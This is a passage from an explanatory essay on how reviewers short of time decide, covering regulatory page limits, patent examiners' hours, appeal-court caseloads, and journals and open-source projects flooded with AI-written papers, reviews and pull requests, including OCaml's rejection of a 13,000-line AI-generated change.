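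Full explanations also protect the public, because an agency that has to answer each serious objection can't easily hide a favour to one company. American courts began to demand them around 1970, fearing that agencies were too close to the industries they regulated. Wagner thinks the courts' demand went badly wrong in practice, but going back to a few paragraphs of explanation would make such favours somewhat easier to hide.

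Some subjects are also inherently complicated. The EPA wrote separate air pollution rules for different industries because coke ovens and boatyards, for example, release different chemicals and need different equipment. The final rules averaged 39 pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at roughly 1,000 words a page. A boat builder could read its rule in under three hours, but an environmental group following all 90 rules would need about 244 hours, not counting the supporting documents. Detail that helps a regulated company can therefore exhaust a group trying to oversee the agency.

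An agency could separate useful detail from excess by testing a rule on readers. It could give some plant managers the full rule and others a version with some passages cut, then ask both groups what the rule requires at a particular plant. If both groups answered equally well, the cut passages weren't helping managers. The agency would have to repeat the test with lawyers and congressional staff, because a paragraph that is useless to a manager may help a judge understand why the agency rejected a cheaper alternative.

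If detail prevents disputes, detailed rules should need fewer clarifications after they take effect than vaguer rules on similar subjects. The EPA revised about 70% of its air pollution rules at least once, and those rules averaged 2.5 technical amendments or clarifications each. Length didn't prevent every problem, but we can't tell whether it prevented some without comparing these rules with shorter ones.

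An experiment would give a better answer. The law professor Jennifer Nou has suggested choosing some rulemaking procedures at random, an idea that Potter welcomed. For example, an agency could cap the length of comments on a random half of its proposals. If the rules with capped comments lost in court more often or needed more corrections than the others, the cap had probably excluded useful information.

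### Page limits on environmental reviews

In June 2023 Congress tried limiting the length of environmental reviews directly. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as approving a pipeline. The 2023 amendments limit a full environmental impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and a simpler review, called an environmental assessment, to 75. Citations and appendices don't count towards these limits. The amendments also set deadlines of two years for impact statements and one year for assessments.

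Regulations from 1978 had already said that an impact statement should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for an unusually complex project. Agencies often ignored this, and final statements completed between 2013 and 2018 averaged more than 600 pages. Courts could reject a review for leaving something out, so being brief was riskier for an agency than exceeding a nonbinding limit. The 2023 law made the limits binding, though an agency could still be sued for an omission.

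The White House's environmental council had already defined a page as 500 words, not counting maps, tables and graphs, so that agencies couldn't get around a page limit by fitting more words on each page. At that length, 150 pages is 75,000 words, which takes a little over five hours to read, and 300 pages takes about ten and a half hours. An official deciding on a large project could reasonably read that much.

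Appendices are a bigger gap in the limit, because they can be any length. In its reviews of offshore wind farms, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management has put its analysis of less serious effects in an appendix, so that the main text concentrates on the most serious ones. This saves time for readers who trust the bureau's judgment about which effects are serious, but a fishing association that disagrees has to read the appendix as well, so the limit doesn't reduce the amount it has to read.

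In 2025 the environmental council withdrew its government-wide regulations, and departments wrote their own procedures. Several of these require an official to certify that the review covers the most important matters within the page limit, and that anything left out or treated briefly was less important. The certificate gives outsiders a named person to hold responsible, but it doesn't list what was left out.

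In May 2025, the Supreme Court also made it less risky for agencies to leave things out of impact statements. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. A lower court had found the railway's impact statement of more than 3,600 pages inadequate, partly because it didn't fully examine the effects of extra oil drilling and refining elsewhere. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the lower court. The majority told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their reviews.

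If Wagner is right about why agencies write too much, this decision could shorten reviews more than the page limits do, because it reduces the penalty for leaving something out. The two effects will be hard to separate because the decision and the limits came less than two years apart. Deference also protects an agency that leaves out something important. Opponents have less to read in a 150-page review, but if they find a serious gap, they are now less likely to persuade a court to act.

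## Patent examiners and appeal judges with less time per case

The US Patent and Trademark Office gives its examiners a set number of hours for each application and reduces that number whenever it promotes them. This comes close to an experiment on reading time, because researchers can compare the same examiner's decisions with more time and with less.

The law presumes that a patent application qualifies. An examiner must state a legal ground to refuse it, and must grant the patent if they can't find one in the time available. Even a refusal may not end the examiner's work, because the applicant can change the wording, dispute the reasons or pay to continue the examination.

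Some grounds for refusal concern only the application itself, such as failing to describe the invention properly. Others require a search of the "prior art", meaning earlier patents and publications. An examiner can show that an invention isn't new with one earlier document that covers it. Showing that it is obvious usually requires finding several documents that each cover part of it, then explaining why a skilled person would have combined them. Obviousness takes the longest to argue and is the most common ground for rejecting at least part of an application.

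Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including the search, the written rejection and the replies to the applicant's lawyer. In 2010 one examiner told the patent office's consultants that this was "not enough time to do a proper job".

### Promotions that cut an examiner's hours

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners as they rose through federal pay grades GS-7 to GS-14. Each promotion cut their hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. Supervisors hand out applications more or less at random within each technical group, so a promotion shouldn't bring an examiner better applications.

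The table uses figures from Frakes and Wasserman's 2014 working paper, which covers 1.4 million applications. The hours are for artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. The last two columns show how many percentage points an examiner's grant rate had risen since GS-7.

| Grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate | Rise after controlling for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
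| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14, can sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Suppose an examiner needs 30 hours to properly refuse a particular application. She has that time at GS-12, but after a promotion to GS-13 she has to take the extra hours from another application or grant a patent she might have refused a month earlier.

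Experience could also change how examiners decide, but Frakes and Wasserman could partly separate its effect from that of promotion because promotions don't arrive on a fixed timetable. An examiner's grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down if she stayed at the same grade. Among examiners who had been at GS-14 for more than eight years, the rate was about 7 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. If long service simply made examiners more lenient, the rate should have kept rising. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners learn to build better rejections with experience, but that each promotion takes away some of the time they need to do so.

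The 19-point rise is about 28% of the average grant rate of 68%. Frakes and Wasserman separately estimate that if the office gave every examiner the hours of a GS-7, its overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points, or nearly 20%. That would mean 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. The estimate uses the column without the experience control, so it is probably too high if experience explains part of the rise.

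The last two promotions also reduce supervision, because examiners can then sign decisions alone. In the estimates that control for experience, those two steps account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points. A more cautious estimate of the effect of time is therefore the 5-point rise between GS-7 and the first stage of GS-13, where hours fell by 39% and the formal supervision rules did not change.

Frakes and Wasserman doubt that weaker supervision explains much of the rest. Rejections for obviousness declined most, and obviousness is the ground that takes the most time. Examiners who were merely slacking would have had less reason to neglect that ground in particular. Supervisors would also have had to relax their checks at each promotion and then gradually tighten them to produce the later fall in grant rates.

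The direct signs of weaker examination are smaller than the change in grants. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of rejections based on obviousness fell by 4.4 points, from an average of about 45%. The share of cited prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 points, from an average of about 55%. The examiner's share of citations is a crude measure of how much examiners search, partly because it covers only applications that became patents.

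### Were the extra patents invalid?

Courts rule on the validity of very few patents, so Frakes and Wasserman had to infer whether the others were valid. They assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, which would make many of the extra grants mistakes. As further evidence, they looked at whether owners paid to keep their patents in force. Patents that an examiner issued at GS-14 were 22 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than those the same examiner issued at GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight.

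The extra patents alone can't explain the eight-year difference in renewal rates, so something else must also have lowered renewals. The office-wide estimate implies grant rates of roughly 54% with a GS-7's hours and 73% with a GS-14's, so the extra patents make up about a quarter of those issued at GS-14. Even if owners abandoned all of these and renewed all the others, the renewal rate would fall by only about 26 points.

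Renewal also measures whether a patent is worth its fees, not whether it is valid. A company may abandon a valid patent on a product nobody buys, or keep paying for an invalid one that deters competitors.

Frakes and Wasserman used a better test in a later study of drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020). They treated the European decision as a second opinion on patents that the American office had already granted. Drug companies nearly always apply in Europe too, where the legal standards are similar but examiners have more time and work in teams. The second opinion is imperfect because European examiners also make mistakes.

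They compared patents on a drug's active ingredient with secondary patents, which cover features such as the dose or the way a patient takes the drug. Companies usually file secondary patents later, so these expire later and can delay cheaper generic versions. Secondary patents are also harder to judge. An examiner can search for a chemical structure quite easily, but deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug was obvious takes a wider search and more judgement.

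Europe allowed a smaller share of the secondary patents that American examiners granted in the year after a promotion. The share fell by 9.7 percentage points, from a typical level of about 86%. For active-ingredient patents it fell by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The sample included only 162 active-ingredient patents, compared with 948 secondary ones, but the difference between the two drops was still fairly clear, at 7.4 points with a standard error of 2.2.

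The share of secondary patents that the European Patent Office allowed crept back up within a year of the promotion. Examiners may have adapted to having less time per case. They might also have worked more carefully to win promotion and relaxed afterward, although Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners whose patents did well in Europe were not promoted any faster than others.

A February 2010 reform avoids that problem because it gave every examiner two more hours per application without promoting anyone. European examiners then allowed a larger share of the secondary patents that American examiners granted, while the results for patents on active ingredients didn't change. This is some of the best evidence that time itself mattered.

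*What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) argues that the patent office can't just give examiners more time and hope for more thorough work. It reports that examiners wrote "cut-and-paste rejections", and it found little difference during examination between patents that later survived in court and those that judges struck down. It recommends closer examination of important drug patents, but examiners would have to use the extra time to investigate each invention.

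Some legal scholars think it is cheaper to let courts sort out bad patents than to give examiners more time, because few patents matter enough for a lawsuit. For secondary drug patents, however, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time would cost less than the litigation it prevented. Patients would also get some generic drugs sooner. But companies expecting lower profits might develop fewer new drugs, so the overall benefit is uncertain.

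### Immigration appeals and unrelated civil cases

Federal appeal courts have a similar imbalance. When someone appeals a trial court's ruling, the judges can affirm it, reverse all or part of it, or send the case back. They have more power than a reviewer with only a veto, because they can sometimes substitute their own answer. But the ruling stands unless they find a reason to disturb it.

*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) studied what happened when two federal appeals courts suddenly received far more cases. In February 2002, the attorney general promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 immigration cases. The Justice Department's immigration appeals board began having single members decide most of them, often without giving reasons. Many more immigrants then appealed to the federal courts. Most of the new cases went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont,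 and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Each court's caseload rose by more than 40%.

Huang looked at appeals in civil cases from the trial courts, such as contract and employment disputes, rather than at the immigration appeals themselves. The new immigration appeals might have been weaker or stronger than earlier ones, so their outcomes couldn't show whether the judges were deciding differently. Immigration appeals skip the trial courts, so they could have affected the civil cases only once both reached the appeal judges. Huang left out criminal and prisoner cases because the law on those was changing at the time.

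He compared the two flooded courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, with the other nine numbered circuits, where immigration appeals rose much less. If a new law or a national change in the kinds of civil cases had reduced reversals, they should have fallen in those nine too, but they stayed fairly steady. After three years, the reversal rate in the flooded courts was about 4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The earlier rates were about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth, so roughly a third of the people who would have won at least something in a civil appeal no longer did.

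The Second Circuit had already been through a different shortage. Judges began leaving in 1996, and by early 1998 five of its 13 seats were empty because the Senate wouldn't confirm replacements. Reversals fell sharply, then rebounded after four new judges arrived in the second half of 1998.

This episode makes a political explanation less likely. Republican presidents had appointed four of the five judges who left, and President Clinton, a Democrat, appointed all the new ones. The court therefore moved towards Democratic appointees both when reversals fell and when they recovered.

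Huang also checked whether people had started bringing different kinds of civil appeals. The number of appeals declined gently, as it did in the other circuits, and the fall in reversals remained when he excluded appeals by people without lawyers and cases involving the federal government. Because only two courts were flooded, the estimate is probably less certain than its standard error of about one point suggests. The earlier crisis was a separate event and gives the result some support, but that evidence comes from only one of the same two courts.

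Judges have given several reasons why a busy court would affirm more often. Ruggero Aldisert, a federal appeal judge, warned that colleagues might affirm because a reversal requires a long, researched opinion. Patricia Wald, another appeal judge, said that time pressure led courts to dispose of too many cases on the ground that someone had failed to raise a point properly at the earlier stage. Such rulings usually hurt the person appealing, who has to show that the trial court made an error and that they objected at the right time.

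Fewer reversals don't necessarily mean worse decisions. One reason to trust appeal judges over a trial judge is that they have more time to think. If they lose that advantage, letting more rulings stand may be sensible, and forcing them to reverse at the old rate could introduce new mistakes. Huang's figures can't show which rulings were wrong, but they suggest that a person's chance of winning depended partly on how many unrelated cases were waiting in the same court.

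### Adding judges to state courts

If too many cases lead judges to reverse less, adding judges might lead them to reverse more. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, tested this using more than 700,000 opinions from appeal courts in 24 states between 1970 and 2024. Each extra seat was associated with a rise of 0.50 percentage points in the reversal rate (standard error 0.41). The plausible range runs from a fall of 0.31 points to a rise of 1.31, so the study found no clear effect. One of the paper's tables gives a smaller estimate of 0.3 points, which also shows no clear effect.

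An effect as large as Huang's would fit within that range. The state courts had about 13 authorised judges on average, so a typical one would need about five more to absorb a 40% rise in cases. If those five judges prevented a 4-point fall in reversals, each would account for about 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in Howell's data.

Only four courts gained four or more seats at once: Colorado and Michigan in 1974, Virginia in 2021 and Arizona in 2022. Some estimates changed sign when Howell changed the definition of a large expansion. Legislatures also tend to add judges when caseloads are growing, so new seats may only have kept the shortage from getting worse. Howell couldn't see how many cases each judge had, and he couldn't separate the effect of extra time from the new judges' possible preference for reversing more or less often than their colleagues.

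Another problem is that Howell's records came from CourtListener, a free database that has nearly all the opinions courts publish as precedents but a patchy collection of their other decisions. Courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse, so adding a batch of unpublished decisions can make a court's reversal rate appear to fall. Howell also used software to identify the outcome of each case, and its results differed from his own reading in about 14% of a sample of 100 cases.

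He then tried to reproduce Huang's findings. He got the same estimates from the federal courts' administrative records, which Huang had used. But in CourtListener's data, reversals in the Second Circuit stayed flat through both the vacancy crisis and the immigration surge.

The first result makes a calculation error by Huang unlikely, but it isn't independent confirmation, because any flaw in the records would affect both studies. The second result mostly weakens Howell's own test. If a large change in federal courts doesn't show up in CourtListener's data, which cover those courts better, a smaller change in state courts probably wouldn't either. Howell draws this conclusion himself and considers the question still open.

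The flat line might also reflect a difference in how judges handled published and unpublished decisions. If the administrative records are right and CourtListener has nearly all the published opinions, much of the fall may have occurred in unpublished decisions. Overloaded judges may have continued to scrutinize cases that would set precedents and spent less time on the rest. Howell didn't test this, but someone could by separating published from unpublished decisions in the administrative records.

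### When refusing takes more work than approving

Patent examiners have to build a case to refuse an application, and appeal judges usually have to write more to reverse a ruling than to affirm it. Utah's judges also took longer to refuse a warrant than to approve one. Approval takes less work in all these settings, so reviewers who are short of time can save some by approving.

Reviewers who are short of time can approve a proposal even when the likely harm from a wrong approval makes refusal the better default. A patent examiner may strongly suspect that an invention is obvious and still grant the patent because she hasn't had time to find the documents that would prove it. Where a reviewer can refuse without giving reasons, as many journal editors can, a shortage of time could instead lead to more refusals.

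An institution could therefore change the outcome without giving examiners more time. If applicants had to prove that their inventions weren't obvious, an examiner who ran out of time would refuse the application. That would stop some bad patents, but it would also deny patents to inventors with good applications whenever the examiner was too busy to follow the proof.

In these studies, reviewers' time changed while the applications and appeals stayed roughly the same, so none of them tested longer proposals. Halving the hours for a text halves the time available for each page, as doubling its length would. But extra pages can also contain extra mistakes, each of which may give the reviewer another ground for refusal. A reviewer can also see that a proposal is unusually long and become suspicious, whereas a cut in her hours would give her no reason to suspect the proposal.

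The proposer also chooses the length of a proposal, so the studies could understate the harm from deliberate overload. Companies that apply for patents don't know when their examiner will be promoted and given less time per case, so those that get a hurried examiner are no more likely than others to have something to hide. Someone who sends 500 pages instead of 50 may be doing it to hide something in them.

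The drug patents provide the closest evidence on difficulty. The same promotions worsened decisions about secondary features much more than decisions about active ingredients, so a shortage of time probably matters most when a proposal is hard to judge. Researchers could test the effect of length by checking whether promotion raises an examiner's grant rate more for applications with many claims than for those with few.

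## Journals and software projects flooded with AI-written work

Journal editors and open-source maintainers who have too much to read are more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work. They can turn down a paper or a code change after a quick look, without having to give reasons, and anything they ignore is not published or merged. A patent examiner, by contrast, must give reasons for a refusal, so one who runs out of time tends to grant the patent.

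A flood of weak work also gives reviewers more reason to refuse proposals without reading them. In the earlier example, refusing became the better default once more than one proposal in six was flawed. AI tools have made papers and code much easier to write, so reviewers must search through more of both to find anything they want.

### More papers and more rejections

A task force at the management journal *Organization Science* studied how AI was affecting the journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed close to 7,000 submissions and more than 10,000 reviews, according to I, Science's *AI is writing more in science*. Submissions rose 42% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while the quality of the writing fell. AI-generated text accounts for nearly all of both changes, according to the abstract in HKUST's seminar notice, *More Versus Better* (2026).

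Editors rejected most of the AI-written papers without sending them to referees, the outside experts who advise on a paper. They rarely invited the authors to revise and resubmit, the task force reported in Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III*. Papers with more AI writing were also more likely to fail after referees had read them, according to The Brighter Side's *AI is flooding peer review*.

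Desk rejection kept much of the extra work away from the referees. For every 100 papers the journal used to receive, it now gets 142. If an editor needs 20 minutes to reject a paper, rejecting the extra 42 takes 14 hours. Sending them all to two referees, who each spend two hours per paper, would take 168 hours.

Editors may have rejected the papers for their style alone, so the rejections don't prove that the papers were bad. Referees also turned down more of the AI-heavy papers, which makes that explanation less likely, although referees can recognise AI prose too. Claudine Gartenberg blames AI in combination with "publish-or-perish incentives", since universities reward researchers for how many papers they publish.

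Not every field has had such a surge. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimated that AI writing had reached between 25% and 50% of economics working papers by summer 2026. But growth was uneven across outlets, and figures from journals and conferences showed a smaller rise in submissions. Economists may be using AI mostly on papers they would have written anyway.

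Some journals also seem reluctant to reject AI-written papers. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes three recent requests to referee papers that he thought were largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, and he found each disclosure missing or incomplete. The editors told him they would do nothing about it, and some said they couldn't, though he was free to write a critical review. He was judging by the prose and could be wrong about a paper. If he was right, these editors left the work of dealing with AI-written papers to their referees.

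### Referees who let AI write the review

Referees also have limited time for reviewing, and they usually work unpaid. At ASE, a large software engineering conference, submissions to the main track rose from 408 in 2020 to 1,136 in 2025. Parra, Haiduc and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering*, report that the organisers more than doubled the committee, from 148 people to 326, but the average load grew from 8.27 papers each to 10.45. Keeping the load level would have required about 412 people. In a survey that Parra and colleagues cite, 88% of referees spent over two hours on a single journal paper. At two hours each, ten conference papers would take half a working week.

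A referee in this position can ask an AI system to write the review. The best-known estimate of how often this happens is from Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-generated text. It estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews in full, or more than 15,000, for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

The estimate depends on how well the software recognises AI text, because nobody observed the referees writing their reviews. The two figures imply about 71,000 reviews in total. If the software wrongly flagged one human review in a hundred, fewer than 600 of the 15,000 flagged reviews would be false alarms. The estimate would barely change, but hundreds of people could be unfairly accused. A much higher error rate would make the estimate unreliable.

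At *Organization Science*, over 30% of reviews showed some AI involvement. That is a looser category than ICLR's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The AI-generated writing in the reviews was lower in quality than the human writing and covered a narrower range of topics.

Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers recruited as chairs at AI and human-computer interaction conferences for *Beyond Detection*. All of them said that peer review had been under strain well before generative AI. One said that committee members had 8 to 15 papers each for a single conference, which "tempts people" to use AI to cope. Reviewers who save time this way make more work for senior referees, who now also have to check whether their colleagues' reviews are AI-generated.

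These interviews suggest that AI-written reviews result largely from overload, but some referees may have had the time and not wanted to do the work. A conference could test this by assigning loads at random and checking whether referees with 12 papers submitted more AI-written reviews than those with four. If they did, a ban on AI reviews would not reduce the workload that led to them.

### Caps and fees

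Journals and other outlets have begun to limit how much each author can submit. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) collects several of the new rules.

| Outlet | Rule | Start |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two submissions a month per submitter, on top of an existing limit of three active at once | October 2026 |
| Transactions on Machine Learning Research | A yearly quota per author, with a formula for shared papers | July 2026 |
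| Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory | Three submissions a year for every listed author, with no more than two desk rejections | January 2027, after a pilot |
| The Accounting Review | Eight new submissions per author in any 24 months | In force in 2026 |
| California Management Review | A fee for submitting | September 2026 |

The website arXiv hosts papers that journals may not have reviewed yet. Its monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and arXiv said it hoped authors would now "curate and submit only their best work". The machine learning journal's submissions had tripled in a year, with many people sending four to six papers within a week or two. California Management Review added a fee because its existing caps hadn't been enough.

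Lawford's model shows why a cap might improve the papers as well as reduce their number. Suppose an author has *M* finished papers and may submit only *K* of them. Each paper's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the author knows which papers are better than which. The author submits the best *K*, and their average value is

1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1))

If a journal caps each author at two submissions, an author with two papers submits both, and they average 0.50. An author with four submits the best two, which average 0.70, and an author with ten submits two that average 0.86. So if AI lets someone write ten papers instead of four, the journal receives better work under the cap, even if the extra papers are no better than the old ones. Without a cap, it would receive all ten, which average 0.50.

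The author only needs to rank the papers, not know how good each one is. This helps because authors are poor judges of their chances. Lawford cites a survey from a computer science conference that accepted about a quarter of its papers, in which the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance. But at another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the referees' scores did.

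### Who loses under a cap

A cap on submissions per author treats an author with four excellent papers the same as one with two poor ones. Suppose the first author's papers are worth 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, and the second's are worth 0.40 and 0.30. With a cap of two each, the journal reads four papers that average 0.64. Reading all four of the first author's papers and none of the second's would take the same amount of work and raise the average to 0.90.

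A fee avoids this problem because authors pay for each paper they think is worth the fee. When everyone responds to the fee in the same way, it works better than a cap. If authors have ten papers each and submit an average of two, the reviewed papers average 0.90 under the fee and 0.86 under the cap.

A fee doesn't affect all authors equally, though. A researcher with a large grant may barely notice a fee that stops a colleague from submitting at all. In one of Lawford's examples, each author has 12 papers, and half of the authors feel the fee one and a half times as strongly as the rest. If the fee is high enough to hold submissions to two per author on average, that half submits nothing. The others submit four papers each, including some they would have held back under a cap. The submitted papers then have an average value of 0.83, compared with 0.88 under a cap. That half is shut out entirely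 because Lawford assumes that no paper is worth more than a fixed maximum. Without that limit, an author who found the fee painful might still pay it for an exceptional paper.

Lawford doesn't model new authors separately. A cap doesn't restrict a new author with only one paper, and a shorter queue might help them. But where a rule counts every listed author, a student who writes with a busy supervisor could lose out, because the supervisor may have already reached the year's limit. New authors may also be worse at judging which of their papers is best. If an author's ranking is no better than chance, a cap still reduces the number of papers but doesn't improve their quality.

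Authors can still post 24 papers a year under arXiv's limit of two a month, so most who reach the limit can wait a few weeks to post the next one. The rule will mainly affect people who post in bursts. Coauthors can also take turns as the submitter, so a team of four could post eight papers in a month.

Caps on submissions per author don't limit the number of authors, and authors can send papers to outlets without caps. Caps may also encourage authors to combine papers. Someone with three short papers and two submissions left can merge two of them, and the referee then gets one long paper instead of two short ones.

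Most of these rules are less than a year old. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and warn against treating the announcement of a policy as evidence that it works. They found much less direct evidence on how authors adapt to new rules than on the growth in papers. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026), the editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* doubts that adjusting the present system will be enough and says that journals should redesign research evaluation from scratch.

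### 13,000 lines for the OCaml compiler

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project's code by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers read the request, may ask for revisions, and then either merge it into the code or close it.

In November 2025, the programmer Joel Reymont wanted better debugging for OCaml, a programming language. A debugger pauses a running program to show which line it has reached and what its variables contain. OCaml's native compiler, which turns source code into programs a computer can run directly, didn't give debuggers enough information to do this. Reymont had Anthropic's Claude Code write most of the missing feature, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it and finished the last part. He supervised them for several days and wrote none of the code himself.

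He announced the work in a forum thread, *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, where he called the change "massive" and said it would be fun to review. One reply advised him to show the design to people who knew the compiler before spending more time on it. Another pointed to existing work on the same feature in OxCaml, a separate version of the language, and suggested he help with that. He then submitted more than 13,000 lines as pull request 14369.

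Gabriel Scherer, one of OCaml's maintainers, closed it. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* lists his reasons:

- The AI had named a real OxCaml contributor as the author of some files, which made the copyright unclear.
- Nobody had discussed the design with the maintainers first.
- The project had too few people to review a change of that size.
- The maintainers would have to look after the code for years.
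- The OxCaml developers were already building the same feature.

The copyright problem was separate from the length of the code. Reymont had an AI system compare his version with OxCaml's, and it reported substantial differences, but a contributor to the OxCaml work thought the code was largely a copy. Even if Reymont had settled that question, Scherer would still have needed someone to read 13,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, that would take a compiler specialist about 43 hours, and no maintainer was willing to do it.

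Approving code creates maintenance work beyond the first reading. Reymont's thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)* quotes a reply from the pull request. According to the reply, the project had known for years how to add the feature, but the difficulty was finding a way that "maintainers agree comes at a reasonable maintenance burden". Whoever merges the code has to understand it well enough to repair it when another part of the compiler changes.

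The lack of a design discussion also made the code harder to review. A maintainer can read a two-page plan in minutes and say that the approach won't work. When the code arrives first, someone has to work out the plan from thousands of lines. Reymont found that AI worked most efficiently without such discussion because it needed so little input from him. A maintainer replied that the two ways of working were so different that they were incompatible, and admitted that OCaml had no clear policy on AI-assisted code.

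Reymont's case was better than many. He said all the tests passed, he could follow the code, and he would answer for any problems. But he also said he wasn't a compiler developer by trade and wouldn't have known how to build the feature before. The refusal mainly meant a delay for users, since the OxCaml developers hoped to contribute their own version the following year. Meanwhile, Reymont could run his modified copy, because anyone may change open-source software for their own use.

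OCaml later adopted written rules that don't ban AI but exclude "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand". A maintainer quoted them in *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a forum thread begun by JF, and said that having to guess who had used AI would make people miserable. The maintainer preferred to judge the quality of the result.

### Many small changes at once

A project can also receive too many proposals of ordinary size. Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for database queries that Andrew Lamb helps maintain, had about 300 open pull requests in summer 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes one account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

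Lamb used to review every contribution carefully, believing that anyone who had learned the project well enough to write one deserved an answer. That effort showed commitment. An AI agent can now produce a change that looks much the same from a short instruction, so maintainers can no longer judge a contributor's commitment by the amount of code.

Reviewers may not be able to tell whether code is worth having just by reading it. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) writes that he still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. He complains that many pull requests come with long descriptions of the code but little about the problem behind it. When he comments on one, he often gets what looks like an unedited AI reply within minutes, which he could have got by putting the comment to an AI system himself.

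Authors can also waste a reviewer's time after a review has begun. A maintainer in the OCaml thread described a contributor who reworked an entire pull request during the review, so the review had to start again. In the worst case, as the programmer ezyang (2026) points out, a maintainer finishes a review and nothing comes of it, when ignoring the request at the start would have taken less time.

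Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers rarely accepted pull requests they had flagged as low-effort AI work, or "slop". They typically closed these requests within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The reasons they did give ranged from code that wouldn't build to a feeling that the work looked like AI. The study can't show how many good changes maintainers rejected, and its low acceptance rate is unsurprising because it covers only flagged requests.

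The time spent on even quick refusals adds up. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey which found that large projects were hit hardest and that their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up those duties because of the time he was wasting on AI patches. When a reviewer leaves, the others have less total time to handle the same number of submissions.

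### Limits on number and size

DataFusion has limited how many pull requests one person can have open, after some contributors sent ten or more in a day. Like limits on paper submissions, this makes authors choose what to submit. But it does little about new accounts, which were a large part of DataFusion's problem.

Limiting the number of requests also gives authors a reason to put more into each one, and if only size is limited, they can split a large change into many small requests. A project that wants to reduce the total amount its reviewers read therefore needs both limits.

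Splitting a change into pieces lets a reviewer stop early, even though the total length stays the same. Reymont's 13,000 lines would have made about 43 pieces of 300 lines, each taking roughly an hour to read. If the first five had shown that the design was wrong, the maintainers could have rejected the other 38 without reading them. A reviewer would also be fresher in five separate one-hour sessions than at the end of a 43-hour reading.

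Some changes are hard to split into smaller pieces. A debugger that can find line numbers but not variables is only partly useful, and a project that merges the first 20 pieces and rejects the 21st may be left with code that does nothing. A reviewer who sees one piece at a time can also miss a fault in how they fit together. Agreeing on a design first would reduce both problems, which is one reason maintainers ask for it.

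It is harder to measure how much a smaller change improves the review. Maintainers often write fewer comments per line on a large change, but that doesn't prove they read it less carefully, because much of it may be routine test code. With the maintainers' consent, a project could plant the same error in a short change and a long one and compare how often they find it in each.

### When good work goes unread

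Maintainers lose little by refusing AI-written code that they could have generated themselves. OpenStreetMap's *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?* quotes a policy from the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running AI models. They say that an entirely AI-generated pull request "provides no value" because most maintainers already have the same tools.

Someone who submits an AI-written fix may still have noticed the fault, decided that it matters and checked that the repair works, and a maintainer may not have time for any of this. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal program called SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. He says in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that early AI fixes were usually wrong but that over the past year they have mostly come close to what he needs. He used to receive bug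 reports and fix the bugs only when he had a free evening. Now the reports often come with a usable repair, which he would lose if he refused AI-written code without reading it.

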